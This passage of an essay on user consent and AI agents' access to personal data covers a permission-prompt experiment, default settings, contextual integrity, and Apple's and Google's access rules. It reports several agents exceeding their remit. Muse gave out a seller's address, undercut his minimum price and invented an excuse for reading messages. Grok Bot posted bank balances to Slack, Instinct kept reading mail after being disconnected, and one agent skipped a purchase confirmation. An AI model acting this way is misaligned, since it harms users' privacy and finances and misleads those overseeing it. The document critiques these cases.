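Selection could explain some of this, because people who chose "never" for private information did not get those prompts and could not refuse them. But the 40% already includes everything that "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain the overall result. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomised one, because Yan extended recruitment only for the rule-writing group. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's difference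 from the group that approved everything was still statistically significant, but its difference from the automatic-review group was not.

In this experiment, the model was better at recognising overreach than people were at refusing it. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones. Automatically blocking everything it flagged would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed. Instead, the model referred the overreach to people, who approved 46% of it.

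A defender of prompts can object that participants may have wanted some of these actions, since overreach means only that an action went beyond the task. A traveller may be pleased to be offered insurance for $12, in which case approving it was an exercise of control. The objection is fair for the insurance and the airport call. Yan checked it by asking participants beforehand how they would want an assistant to handle some of these actions. In the groups without rules of their own, about three quarters of the outcomes agreed with what participants had said they wanted a few minutes earlier, and about a quarter did not. That is fairly good agreement, and research on the privacy paradox has often lacked such closely matched questions.

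Participants in all three groups reported high control. The rule writers stopped much less overreach than the other participants, but none of their ratings differed reliably from the others'. A company that measures control by asking users how they feel could therefore choose the least protective design without noticing.

### A stranger at the door

Late in September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and sent the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer was standing outside the house late at night. Muse told him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew none of this, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

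Robb later learned that he had given Muse "always allow" permissions when he connected it to his Marketplace profile. An updated version of the article adds that he had put his pickup address in a template for the agent's replies to buyers. He had still thought Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

The consent failed mainly because it was not informed. Robb knew that Muse had his address and knew roughly what it was for, but he did not understand that "always allow" had removed the moment when he expected to decide. Sellers usually give out an address after agreeing on a time and forming some impression of the buyer, so a seller can put an address in a template for buyers and still expect to choose when to send it. The words "always allow" make it clear that the requests will stop, but they don't list the judgements that the user will no longer get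 to make.

The permission also wasn't very *specific*, since it covered both harmless replies about the keyboard and the disclosure of Robb's address. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps afterwards, but revoking the permission could not take the address back from the buyer.

Muse also failed to follow a clear instruction, which is a different problem from consent. It suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged. Improving how users grant permission would not have prevented this, though a request for approval before Muse discussed the price would have given Robb a chance to catch it.

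### Bank balances in the company Slack

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI company. The agent then posted, under Mac's name, what it called a monthly financial audit in his company's executive Slack channel. The post listed his bank balances and itemised his spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym. When Mac confronted the agent, it apologised and offered to delete the post (Tangermann, 2026, *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*).

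Accounts of the leak's cause differ. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, writes that it came after agents shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the leak to a mix-up between chat names. Both could be true. Sharing a computer could have brought the bank data within reach of Slack, and the confusion over names could then have sent it to the wrong place.

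Mac had given the agent access to his bank records and to Slack, where it could post as him. Judging by his reaction, he believed that his finances would stay private. Each grant was reasonable by itself, but together they failed the condition that consent be *specific*, because neither limited the bank data to his personal affairs or kept it out of his workplace. He also had no good way to be informed about the combination, since people normally approve connections one at a time. Ten connected services form 45 possible pairs, and data can move in either direction within each pair.

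A prompt at the time of connection would not have prevented this unless it had covered bank data and Slack together. A prompt just before posting could have, if it had shown the channel and the content. Mac had connected Slack so that the agent could send messages, and would probably have approved "Allow Grok Bot to send a Slack message?" but would not have approved "Post your bank balances to the executive team?"

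The details of the two incidents come largely from the users, and two incidents can't show how often such things happen. Both men were technically experienced, and Robb, who tests products as part of his job, had gone into it "like a guinea pig". If people like these misjudge what they have granted, less experienced users are unlikely to do better.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

The best argument for prompts is that one well-timed question would probably have prevented the harm in both incidents. A prompt takes only a few seconds, but an agent can't undo giving a stranger the user's address or publishing their finances.

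The evidence supports prompting users before an agent does something like permanently delete a file or publicly announce their travels. People in Yan's first group refused most of these requests, much as people in the group-chat experiment usually removed the secrets they noticed. Users can also know things a reviewer doesn't, such as whether the person asking about the family reunion is really a cousin.

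The case for permission prompts depends on keeping them rare. Yan's first group spent an average of 142 seconds on decisions for one simulated day. At that rate, an assistant that attempted 18 actions every day would make over 6,500 requests a year and take up more than 14 hours of its user's time. Users are very unlikely to read the last thousand requests as carefully as the first 18.

It is less certain how much better people decide when they see fewer prompts. Automatic review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they still approved slightly more of the overreach. They may have taken longer only because the review had removed the easy decisions. Ten requests in a few minutes is still a lot, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen if an agent asked twice a week.

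If prompts are rare, something other than the user must decide which actions need one, and this will usually be a fixed list or a language model. Meta's Sentinel already makes this decision for Muse. The user then depends on the decision being right and on the agent being unable to avoid the prompt. InternetUA reports that a shopper asked an agent only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent bought one with the refund and skipped the usual confirmation. Enforcement by ordinary code matters most for the few actions that always need approval, because a prompt that the agent can skip doesn't protect the user.

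Prompts are much harder to use for controlling what an agent reads. Yan's assistant asked before it read bank transactions or private messages, and most people in the first group refused. But each request covered a whole type of data at once, much like the original decision to connect an account. Apple and Meta's users can't always be sure they gave even that broad permission. For example, a columnist and Meta dispute whether Muse read his Mac messages without permission. A prompt for each message would protect privacy better, but users would soon tire of answering. A prompt for the whole inbox is easy to answer but gives the agent access to nearly everything.

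## What can a user's consent not cover?

At best, a consent prompt ensures that a user understands what data access they are granting and wants to grant it. Even then, the access affects people who never saw the prompt, and some of its effects appear only later.

### The people on the other end

In the earlier invented example, a user who connected their email for a year came out $340 ahead. Suppose the inbox holds mail from 300 correspondents, and connecting it gives each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,500, perhaps because a thief finds their bank details in an old attachment. Their expected loss is $1.50 each, or $450 in total. The user still gains $340, but the user and the correspondents together have an expected loss of $110.

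Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Here, the user's gain of $340 is too small to compensate for the $450 of harm. Asking all 300 correspondents for permission would cost more than the harm itself. If each spends five minutes on the request and values their time at $20 an hour, the total is $500.

The result depends on the invented figures, and the total turns positive if the harm falls below about $1.13 per person. Correspondents may also benefit from quicker replies, and if those were worth 50 cents to each of them, the loss of $110 would become a gain of $40. The example therefore can't show that real assistants do more harm than good, only that the user's consent doesn't settle whether they do.

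Suppose everyone has 300 correspondents and connects their inbox on these terms. Each person gains $340 from their own assistant and loses $450 through other people's, so everyone is $110 worse off than if nobody had connected. But someone who refuses alone gives up the $340 and still loses the $450. Connecting is therefore the better choice for each person, as the privacy calculus predicts, and people who say that refusing won't protect them are largely right. Someone who counted only how many people granted access would conclude that everyone approves.

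*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports critics' concern that the agent's memory could include users' friends, family and contacts, who have no way to opt out. The article says 3.9 billion people could be affected, but that figure counts everyone who uses Meta's services, so it is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

Chatbots raise a similar problem when a user pastes in a friend's message to ask what it means. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six developers and found that all of them trained their models on users' chats by default. Most let the user opt out and some did not, but the friend had no say in either case.

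### Judging a flow by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, starts from social norms rather than consent. She introduced it in 2004 and developed it in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. Each social setting, such as medicine, friendship or work, has norms about how information should travel, and a flow of information respects privacy when it follows them. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about an illness that a patient disclosed in confidence, but telling the patient's employer the same fact would break the norm.

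To describe a flow, Nissenbaum specifies five elements. Here they are for an email in which a friend tells the user about her divorce:

| Element | The friend writes to the user | The assistant reads the email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The friend | The user, through the connection |
| Recipient | The user | The assistant and the company that runs it |
| Subject | The friend and her husband | The same |
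| Kind of information | News of a divorce | The same |
| Terms | In confidence | The company's terms, which the friend hasn't seen |

Three of the five elements have changed. The user's consent helps set the new terms, but in this theory consent is only one possible term, along with confidentiality, payment and legal duty. It can't free the user to share what the friend wrote in confidence.

Nissenbaum treats a new flow of information that breaks an established norm as suspect at first, but thinks it can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old arrangement did. An assistant that reminds the user to call the friend on a hard day might meet this standard, but using the news to offer her a divorce lawyer would not.

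### Hasn't a secretary always read the mail?

Defenders of assistants can reply that people have long shown others' letters to secretaries. Anyone who writes to a company director expects someone else to open the envelope. Software has also read email for decades. Spam filters have to examine every message, and nobody asks the senders first.

This is a good reply for a lot of mail. A supplier who sends an invoice has no reason to care whether a clerk or a program enters it in the accounts. Senders' consent also can't be a general requirement, because ordinary correspondence would be impossible if every recipient needed permission to get help with it.

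The comparison with a secretary who opens the post works less well for a friend's email. People who know about the secretary can mark a letter "personal" or phone instead. The friend probably doesn't know that an assistant can read the user's email. The user could add a line about the assistant to their outgoing mail, but this would come too late for the messages already in the account.

A secretary who reads a letter works for its recipient, usually has a duty of confidence, and can lose the job for gossiping. The company behind an assistant has its own interests and handles many more inboxes. If someone writes to 300 people and 30 of them use the same assistant, the company processes that person's letters in 30 accounts, even if the person has deliberately avoided its products. This matters less if the company keeps the accounts strictly separate, which is fairly close to having 30 secretaries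 who never meet. If the company pools the accounts, the comparison with a secretary no longer holds.

Gmail's history suggests that objections depend heavily on what the software does with the mail. Few people minded spam filters. But when Google launched Gmail in 2004, it scanned messages to choose adverts, and privacy groups protested, partly on behalf of senders who had no Gmail account. In 2017 Google announced that it would stop using the content of mail to personalise adverts. The secretary reply is therefore convincing if an assistant uses the mail only to help the person who received it, but much less convincing if the assistant also uses it for the company's own ends.

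### Facts that nobody disclosed

An agent can also infer a sensitive fact from records that are harmless on their own. In another invented case, a woman connects her bank account so an assistant can find forgotten subscriptions, her email so it can manage her travel, and her calendar so it can arrange meetings. Over the next month she cancels a wine subscription, swaps a diving holiday for a walking one, and blocks out two mornings four weeks apart without giving a reason.

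Suppose that 3% of users like her are pregnant, and that pregnant users are five times as likely as others to cancel the wine, four times as likely to change the holiday and five times as likely to block out the mornings. Any one of these clues alone raises the probability of pregnancy from 3% to between 11% and 13%. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, all three together multiply the odds by 100 (5 × 4 × 5), from 3:97 to 300:97, which is a probability of about 76%.

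The woman agreed to each connection and might well do so again, but she hasn't told anyone that she may be pregnant. She could have agreed in advance to "any conclusion the assistant draws", but that consent would not be *specific*. It could hardly be informed either, since the company would have to list conclusions it hadn't yet drawn. Better permission scopes would not solve the problem, because each of the three records was relevant to the task she had connected the account for.

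A friend who saw her turn down a glass of wine might also guess that she is pregnant, and nobody thinks she could forbid that. But the assistant has three clues to the friend's one, and most friends have the tact to say nothing. A tactful assistant could even be useful, for example by checking an airline's rules on pregnancy before offering her a flight late in the pregnancy. The guess becomes dangerous when the assistant stores it, passes it on or acts on it. It would also be wrong for roughly one in four women with these records, and a message to her mother about the baby would be bad whether or not she is pregnant.

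The companies know about this problem. OpenAI's (2026) report on its privacy hackathon includes "inference risk" among the "emerging realities" that participants tried to address. Companies with many products have more data to combine. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Google and Meta disclose that they may use customer data from their other services.

Contextual integrity explains what went wrong here better than consent does. The assistant received the records under the norms of household errands, but a medical fact was inferred from them, and much stricter norms apply to medical facts. However, the theory applies to information passing from one party to another, and nobody sent the medical fact to anyone. One can treat the inference as a new kind of information that the company has received. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open which inferences are part of the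 help the woman wanted.

### After the user says stop

In August 2026, Spear Street Technology's email assistant Instinct, then invitation-only, became the best-known case of this problem. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected it from her Google account, but three hours later it summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), which lists reports from TechCrunch and the security company Norton, explains that the connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies of her mail to search. The last stored message apparently dated from before the disconnection.

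Revocation had therefore worked in the technical sense that Google no longer gave Instinct new mail, but revoking a token doesn't delete what an app has already downloaded. Instinct had some reason to keep copies, because a stored index makes searching faster and a user may disconnect by mistake. Using the copies after a user disconnects is much harder to defend, because the user has said as clearly as the product allows that they want the assistant to stop reading their mail.

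Spear Street replied that it took its first users' worries seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions. The AI Incident Database's *Instinct* page lists this reply under another complaint from the same day, by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant had sent an innocuous email without checking with her. The reply doesn't directly answer Vo's complaint about stored mail.

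Five days after the incident, Instinct revised its terms. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) lets users revoke access to Google's services and request deletion of the data collected through them. These are separate steps, although deleting an Instinct account also deletes the Google data. In October, Bhatia still warned in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026) that disconnecting Gmail does not delete stored emails. The warning links to a post by Vo, so it isn't independent confirmation of what she reported, but Instinct's policy also treats disconnecting and deletion as separate steps. Bhatia, who values privacy, had connected Gmail anyway because wedding plans and work had left important emails unanswered.

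OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. Its help page on Google apps says that disconnecting an app "does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories", which users must delete separately. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that even after a chat is deleted, a memory summary built from it can survive for another 30 days. Someone with a dot would be unwise to assume that disconnecting an app erases more than it does in ChatGPT. Muse's "forget" instruction is also separate from disconnecting, and the time limits on permissions that Axios describes set when access ends, not when the data is deleted.

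An assistant can read a user's data without keeping an index of it. Some connectors in Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, read email or calendars only when the user asks. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* explains that these connectors need no lasting copy, so disconnecting them leaves no index to delete. Other Le Chat connectors do index content. Reading only on request makes withdrawing consent much more effective, though an old chat can still quote an email. It also means the assistant can't watch for a price drop or a cancelled flight.

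Training is the hardest use to reverse. A model learns from an example by slightly adjusting a very large number of internal values, so there is no separate record to delete. Instinct's policy rules out training on data received from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Users can opt out of training on other information, such as what they type to the assistant, but only for the future. The company may keep using models it has already trained, and may still train on material flagged for safety review.

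Contextual integrity gives no single answer about withdrawal because norms about keeping information differ between settings. Patients expect a doctor to keep their records after they leave, because the records may matter in a later illness. People don't expect a house-sitter to keep photographs of their post. An assistant's index of a former user's mail is closer to the photographs, because it was made to help someone who no longer wants the help.

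### Data that travels on

Many tasks require an assistant to give data to other services, which may use their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, makes this easier. New America compares it to a USB-C plug and notes that it lets memory and context move between apps, although most users will never hear of it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a physiotherapist, and the assistant sends details of their injury to three booking services. Each service uses three suppliers, such as a model provider and a hosting company, so thirteen parties, including the assistant's maker, now hold the details. If the user later wants them deleted, they may not know whom to ask. Even if the request reaches all thirteen parties and each independently has a 95% chance of carrying it out properly, the chance that every copy is deleted is only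 51%.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes agents assembled from models, tools, memory and sub-agents, which different parties may run. A person supervising the work may see only the final result, while another company holds the logs that would show where the data went. The report came out of a three-day meeting of thirty specialists in Valencia in March 2026. It gives their expert judgement and doesn't measure how often data goes where it shouldn't.

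It also describes a dilemma in tracing leaks. Somebody must record what each agent received and did, but that record is another copy of the data. A log of the physiotherapy search, for example, would record the injury. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, limits on who can read them, and shorter retention for routine data than for evidence that a regulator might need. These measures would reduce the exposure but not remove it.

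Contracts can apply some of the user's conditions to other companies that receive the data. Instinct's policy allows outside model providers to process Google data only to help provide the service and for certain legal purposes, and bars them from training on it. This is much better than sharing the data without conditions, and it fits contextual integrity well because the terms still apply after the data is shared. But the user has to trust each company to enforce the terms on the next company that receives the data.

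Delegation can also make a user a third party to someone else's assistant. If two friends let their assistants arrange a dinner, one assistant may tell the other about its user's allergy and free evenings. The other assistant could then keep those details in memory, even though that user has never used it and can't instruct it to forget them. The user consented to arranging a dinner, but it is far from clear that this consent covered keeping the details afterward.

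### Which norms apply to an agent?

Contextual integrity works best where people already agree on the norms. The agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack broke a norm that almost everyone would recognise, but few cases are that clear. People could compare an assistant that reads personal mail to a secretary, a spam filter or an eavesdropper, and they would judge the same flow of information differently in each case. Assistants also work across several settings. If someone lets an assistant read messages from both a boss and a sister to plan the week, there is no established rule for what information from one it may share with the other.

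Asking people what they expect won't necessarily settle whether a use of their data is acceptable. Many chatbot users doubt that their conversations will stay private, but they may expect exposure because they feel powerless to stop it. If whatever people expect becomes the norm, a company can make a practice acceptable by continuing it until people stop being surprised. Nissenbaum's test of whether a flow of information serves the purposes of its setting is meant to prevent this, but people can disagree about what friendship requires, or how much privacy to give up for a quicker reply.

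Researchers could show people emails those people have sent and ask whether the recipient's assistant should be allowed to read each one, remember it or pass it to another service. If senders readily agreed for invoices but not for news of a divorce, the norms would be clearer than they seem now. If senders disagreed about the same kind of message, even a considerate user would have no shared norm to follow.

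## Which access settings should an assistant start with?

People may never agree on whether an assistant should read a friend's email, but its maker still has to choose a default setting, and many users will never change it. Much of what a company later calls consent is therefore users leaving the default in place, whether they were happy with it or had given up.

### Why defaults matter

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people taking an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. Some saw an empty box next to the words "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48% agreed by ticking it. Others saw an empty box next to "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96% agreed by leaving it empty. In a further experiment, the researchers separated the wording of the question from the preselected answer and found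 that each had its own effect.

If nobody ticked a box against their own wishes, about 48% of these people wanted more surveys, 4% did not, and the outcome for the other 48% depended on how the researchers asked.

Defaults can influence people in several ways. Changing one takes *effort*, but ticking a box takes about a second, so the effort that matters is probably thinking about the question. Users may also treat a default as *implied advice*, assuming that the product's builders chose a sensible setting. And a default gives people a *reference point* from which they count gains and losses. If an assistant starts with the inbox connected, disconnecting it means losing help, whereas connecting it later means giving up privacy, and Winegar and Sunstein's respondents wanted far more money to give up privacy than they would pay to keep it.

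The remedy depends on why people keep the default. An easier settings page reduces effort but does little for someone who takes the default as advice. That person needs to know that the company gains from a broad setting. Asking every user to choose, with no answer preselected, largely removes the default as a reference point, but it takes up everyone's time and adds to the requests that already tire people.

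In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested different designs of cookie notices, the banners that ask about tracking, on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site. When visitors had to tick the boxes themselves, only about 0.1% allowed cookies for every purpose or company. Far more accepted everything when the site had ticked the boxes for them, and visitors also accepted tracking more readily when the choice was a plain yes or no.

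But visitors could ignore the notice and carry on shopping, so some of the other 99.9% may never have considered the question. If a user never opens the settings, leaving an inbox disconnected is no more an informed choice than leaving it connected, although it exposes less data.

### What each explanation recommends

If people make sound trades when they give up privacy, a default should save them work. The company would set the default to what most informed users want, explain it clearly and make it easy to change. To learn what those users want, it could show a random sample of new users what the assistant would read, then ask them to choose a setting with none preselected.

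Choosing the default that most users would prefer can still do harm if the wrong setting hurts some people more than others. Suppose that, of 100 fully informed users, 70 would each gain $40 a year from letting an assistant keep a long-term memory and 30 would each lose $100. If nobody changes the default, starting with memory on produces $2,800 in gains and $3,000 in losses, so users as a group would be better off with it off. If half of the people on the wrong setting switch, the net gain is $1,400 when memory starts off and $1,300 when it starts on.

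The starting setting also affects people who later change it. If memory starts off, someone who turns it on after two months has missed two months of help, and if it starts on, the assistant has already stored two months of data about someone who turns it off then.

If people are resigned to sharing their data, the sample of new users would mislead the company, because many would choose the broad setting without liking the terms. Broad access should therefore be off by default, because people who see no point in resisting won't look for a switch to turn it off.

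Users who refuse access should also lose only the feature that needs the data. A user who won't connect an inbox should still be able to forward one booking and have the assistant put it in the calendar. An all-or-nothing offer would confirm the belief that refusing is pointless. The most revealing access should require more than a single tap, because a single tap gives a resigned person no reason to stop and reconsider.

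People should face these extra steps only when granting access, never when refusing it. Draper and Turow blame confusing privacy options for people's resignation. Even well-placed steps take time, though. If a million people who really want a feature each spend an extra minute turning it on, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total.

### Five settings for one assistant

Suppose a household assistant books travel, pays bills and answers routine mail. The two explanations suggest these starting points:

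| Setting | If people judge the trade worthwhile | If people have given up on control |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Travel and appointments only, with the whole inbox as an option | Off; the user forwards messages or names senders |
| Send mail | Drafts on; approval before sending, which the user can lift for routine replies | Drafts on request; approval before every message |
| Read messages | Off, with a choice for each conversation | Off; no single switch for all conversations |
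| Pay | Approval for each payment, with a small spending limit as an option | Off; once on, approval for every payment |
| Remember | On for preferences the user has stated, with a list to check | Off; the assistant deletes its notes when a task ends |

**Read mail.** Even a user who weighs everything carefully may not want the assistant to start with access to the whole inbox. In the earlier invented example, access limited to travel and appointments was worth more than full access. Gmail's scopes can't limit access by topic, so the assistant's maker would have to filter the mail before the model sees it. OpenAI already lets business administrators filter by approved sender. The maker would still hold a token for the entire account, so people who mistrust the company have a reason to prefer forwarding.

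**Send mail and pay.** The explanations support nearly the same setting here, because approval prompts work best for actions like these. Muse already asks users to confirm purchases. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Heer (2026) thinks there are good reasons for this, even though it makes the agent less useful for shopping. Paying also doesn't require access to a bank account's history. An assistant with a $50 prepaid card can buy a train ticket without learning the user's salary.

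Letting an assistant **read messages** usually helps less than letting it read a crowded inbox, because most people see their own messages within hours, and messages are often more intimate. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Ma (2026) describes a Meta employee who said Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a message from her sister on the encrypted service Signal. The sister had no say in the setting. Some people would be glad of such a reminder, but if these reminders unnerve employees of the company that makes Muse, a general "allow messages" switch probably gives other users too little idea of what to expect.

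**Remember.** The explanations differ most over memory. Memory becomes more useful over time, so an informed user may well want it on from the start. A resigned user sees a growing file as further evidence that companies keep everything. One compromise would be to keep what the user has deliberately told the assistant, such as a preference for aisle seats, and delete what the assistant has inferred unless the user approves it.

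A company won't usually know which explanation fits a particular user. A willing user can loosen a stricter starting setting in a minute or two, but a broader one could expose a resigned user's correspondence for years. This is a reason to use the stricter column for mail and messages. It is less convincing for stated preferences, where the exposure is small and the user has chosen the words.

### Can companies talk users out of a protective default?

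Lauren Willis, a law professor, argued in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014) that protective defaults fail when firms have a strong reason to undo them. Willis cited a US rule that, since 2010, has required banks to get a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases, so the default is no fee. Banks campaigned for customers to opt in, sometimes presenting overdraft coverage as protection that customers were about to lose. Many of those who overdrew most often, and so paid the most in fees, agreed.

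An assistant is well placed to do the same, because it talks to users every day and can ask when they most want help. A traveller who can't find a booking reference is likely to agree if the assistant offers to look through all their mail. Testers have already complained that Muse keeps pressing users to connect accounts. If an assistant asked once a month and each request had a 10% chance of success, about 72% of users would agree within a year. This assumes that past refusals don't make people less likely to agree later, but it shows how repeated requests can undo a default that appears to respect people's preferences.

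The assistant could limit how often it asks. With two requests a year and the same 10% chance of agreeing to each, 19% of users would agree within the year. It could also delay access after users agree. If access began only the next day and users had to confirm it in advance, the user with present bias in the earlier bank account example would refuse, as they did when asked a month ahead. Someone who expected to gain more than they lost would still agree, so the delay would stop few people who had good reasons to connect.

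Such friction protects users only if the company that wants the data can't remove it. Phone and computer operating systems can help because they display the permission screen themselves, as Apple did with its 2021 tracking prompt. They can also set limits that no user can lift. Gruber (2026) explains in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that Muse can't read encrypted iMessage or WhatsApp messages on an iPhone, even if the user agrees to everything it asks for. A fixed limit holds no matter how persuasively a company asks for access, but it also stops people who understand the risk and want the help.

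### The dispute over Muse and a journalist's messages

Macs have allowed much broader access. A permission called Full Disk Access lets a program read nearly everything on the computer, including mail and the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. Gruber thinks many Mac users assume Apple would never let them approve anything really dangerous, because that is how their iPhone works.

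In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his private messages and uploaded his Messages database without permission. He said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company did not believe Muse had done this without the user's consent. He said reading the database required both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector.

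In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) found Aten's account confusing. A follow-up column suggested, without stating outright, that Aten had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read the messages afterward. If so, Heer notes, this might point to a security fault in the Mac itself. It might also mean that Muse was reading a copy it had already made, much as Instinct kept using stored mail after a user disconnected it.

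In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), the Mac developer Manton Reece describes adding code to a Mac app to read the Messages database, which the system blocked. Reece then tried to read the database through another program that did have access, and the Mac displayed a request for approval that Aten would probably have noticed. Jeff Johnson, another developer, tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

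These tests make it very likely that Aten approved Full Disk Access. They don't show whether he declined the Messages connector, because Meta controls that switch, not the Mac. Muse's invented explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications, made matters worse. The two sides may also mean different things by "permission". A person can approve a switch labelled "Full Disk Access", refuse one labelled "Messages", and reasonably believe that the specific refusal overrides the general approval.

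### What Apple changed

On October 2, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access and promised that only "very explicit user action" would open this level of access. Without naming Muse, Apple warned that some developers were exposing users' files, mail and messages without the users' full understanding, and that the danger would grow as AI agents became more capable. Apple also mentioned the people users communicate with, whom most permission screens leave out.

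The new controls arrived on November 16 in a test version of macOS 27.3. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* sets out the steps. For most apps, a dialog now offers access to particular protected folders, and Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, points out that this is the default button. Someone who wants to grant everything must do the following:

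1. Click "Bypass System Protections".
2. Confirm separately that the app may read, change, delete and export all data, view hidden and recently deleted photos, and browse websites as the user.
3. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access".
4. Enter a password and click "Modify Settings".

The process takes six clicks and a password. Apple also created a permission for programs that control other apps, called System & App Protection Override. The user can choose which apps the program may control and whether it must ask each time. An indicator shows when one program is controlling another, and the menu bar lists the apps that have Full Disk Access (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

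This is close to what the resignation account recommends. Granting narrow access is easy, granting broad access takes effort, and Meta can't redesign the screen. But the new screens appear only for new requests, and Apple leaves existing permissions in force. People who gave an agent full access in September therefore keep that setting unless they remove it, even though their experience prompted the change. Asking them once to confirm the old permission would have dealt with this.

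Gruber and other power users had worried that Apple would lock down Full Disk Access. He depends on several apps that can't work properly without it, and he welcomed the November version for giving users more control. Viticci thinks the folder option may help agents spread, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI could use their products inside a few chosen folders. That depends on whether those companies make their agents work well with partial access.

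Developers have more serious complaints, and several concern privacy as well as convenience. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026), Tsai, who makes a spam filter for the Mac, objected that his program needed to read mail but had to request access that also covered messages and browser history. Letting users choose folders should help. But *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that an app still can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out which ones it has, so users have to pick the right folders by hand, following the developer's written instructions. Tsai would also like a read-only option, so that a program could see files but not damage them.

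Such gaps can lead people to grant broad access. A user who picks the wrong folder and can't see why the app doesn't work may well click "Bypass System Protections" to get it working. Letting apps request specific folders and state a reason would make narrow access easier to grant without weakening the warning on broad access.

Heer also worries that people will learn to ignore frightening warning screens if harmless utilities trigger them. His example is a small program that mutes the microphone while the user types, and so has to monitor the keyboard constantly. Apple's exemptions for backup software and assistive technology reduce this problem and spare some disabled users a long procedure, but they don't cover many other useful programs.

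Viticci writes that Apple's own assistant, Siri, has comparable reach without going through the same permission screens, and Heer expects this to put rival agents at a disadvantage. Heer doesn't believe that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, and a company can reasonably know more about its own software than about Meta's. But he finds Apple inconsistent in its concern for the people on the other end of a conversation. By default, an iPhone's backup includes message histories that Apple can decrypt, and a user who turns on stronger encryption can't control whether their friends do.

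### Google's gate for agents

Google has acted on the side that stores the data. On November 24, two of its executives announced the general release of Google's own Model Context Protocol servers for agents that use Workspace, which includes Gmail, Drive and Calendar. Thota and Calder (2026), in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, presented the servers as a source of security controls and trust. New developer terms require agents to use these servers from February 1, 2027.

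Google's terms, as quoted in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), cover any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" and forbid developers to disguise such a tool as something else. Ordinary software, such as a nightly backup, can keep using the older interfaces. An agent that uses them will break the terms and get only the lowest allowance of requests. Besides the MCP servers, agents may use Google's command-line tool, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers* (Faisal, 2026).

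For privacy, the limits on what happens to the data matter more than the route it takes:

- An agent's maker may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorised.
- It must delete the data when the user disconnects.
- Google may impose a 30-day limit on keeping memory indexes and user profiles built from the data.
- Nobody may train a model on it.

The deletion rule combines disconnecting an account with deleting its stored data, which Instinct and ChatGPT have kept as separate steps. If makers comply, a user who disconnects Gmail will no longer have to know that a stored copy exists and ask for its removal. The 30-day limit also makes the "remember" setting less risky by default, but an assistant that had indexed an inbox to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or give it up.

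The rule does much less to limit reading. Google's public Gmail server lets an agent search mail and read whole threads, so the traveller who wants help with one flight confirmation may still expose everything else. Agents can write drafts, but Smith reports that only agents from Google's chosen partners can send, reply or forward. Anthropic's connector for Claude offers all three, while a small developer's agent can't send mail even if the user has approved it. Vetting the companies that can send mail may prevent some fraud and embarrassing errors, but it doesn't stop an unvetted company from reading the mail.

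Business customers and developers have objected that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Smith says that the definition may be broad enough to cover a personal script that sends someone's own inbox to a language model, and that Google has not said who qualifies as a partner. The rule takes away a choice hobbyists had about their own mail. It also protects people unevenly, because Google initially relies on developers to declare that their software is an agent, and the least scrupulous developers are the least likely to do so.

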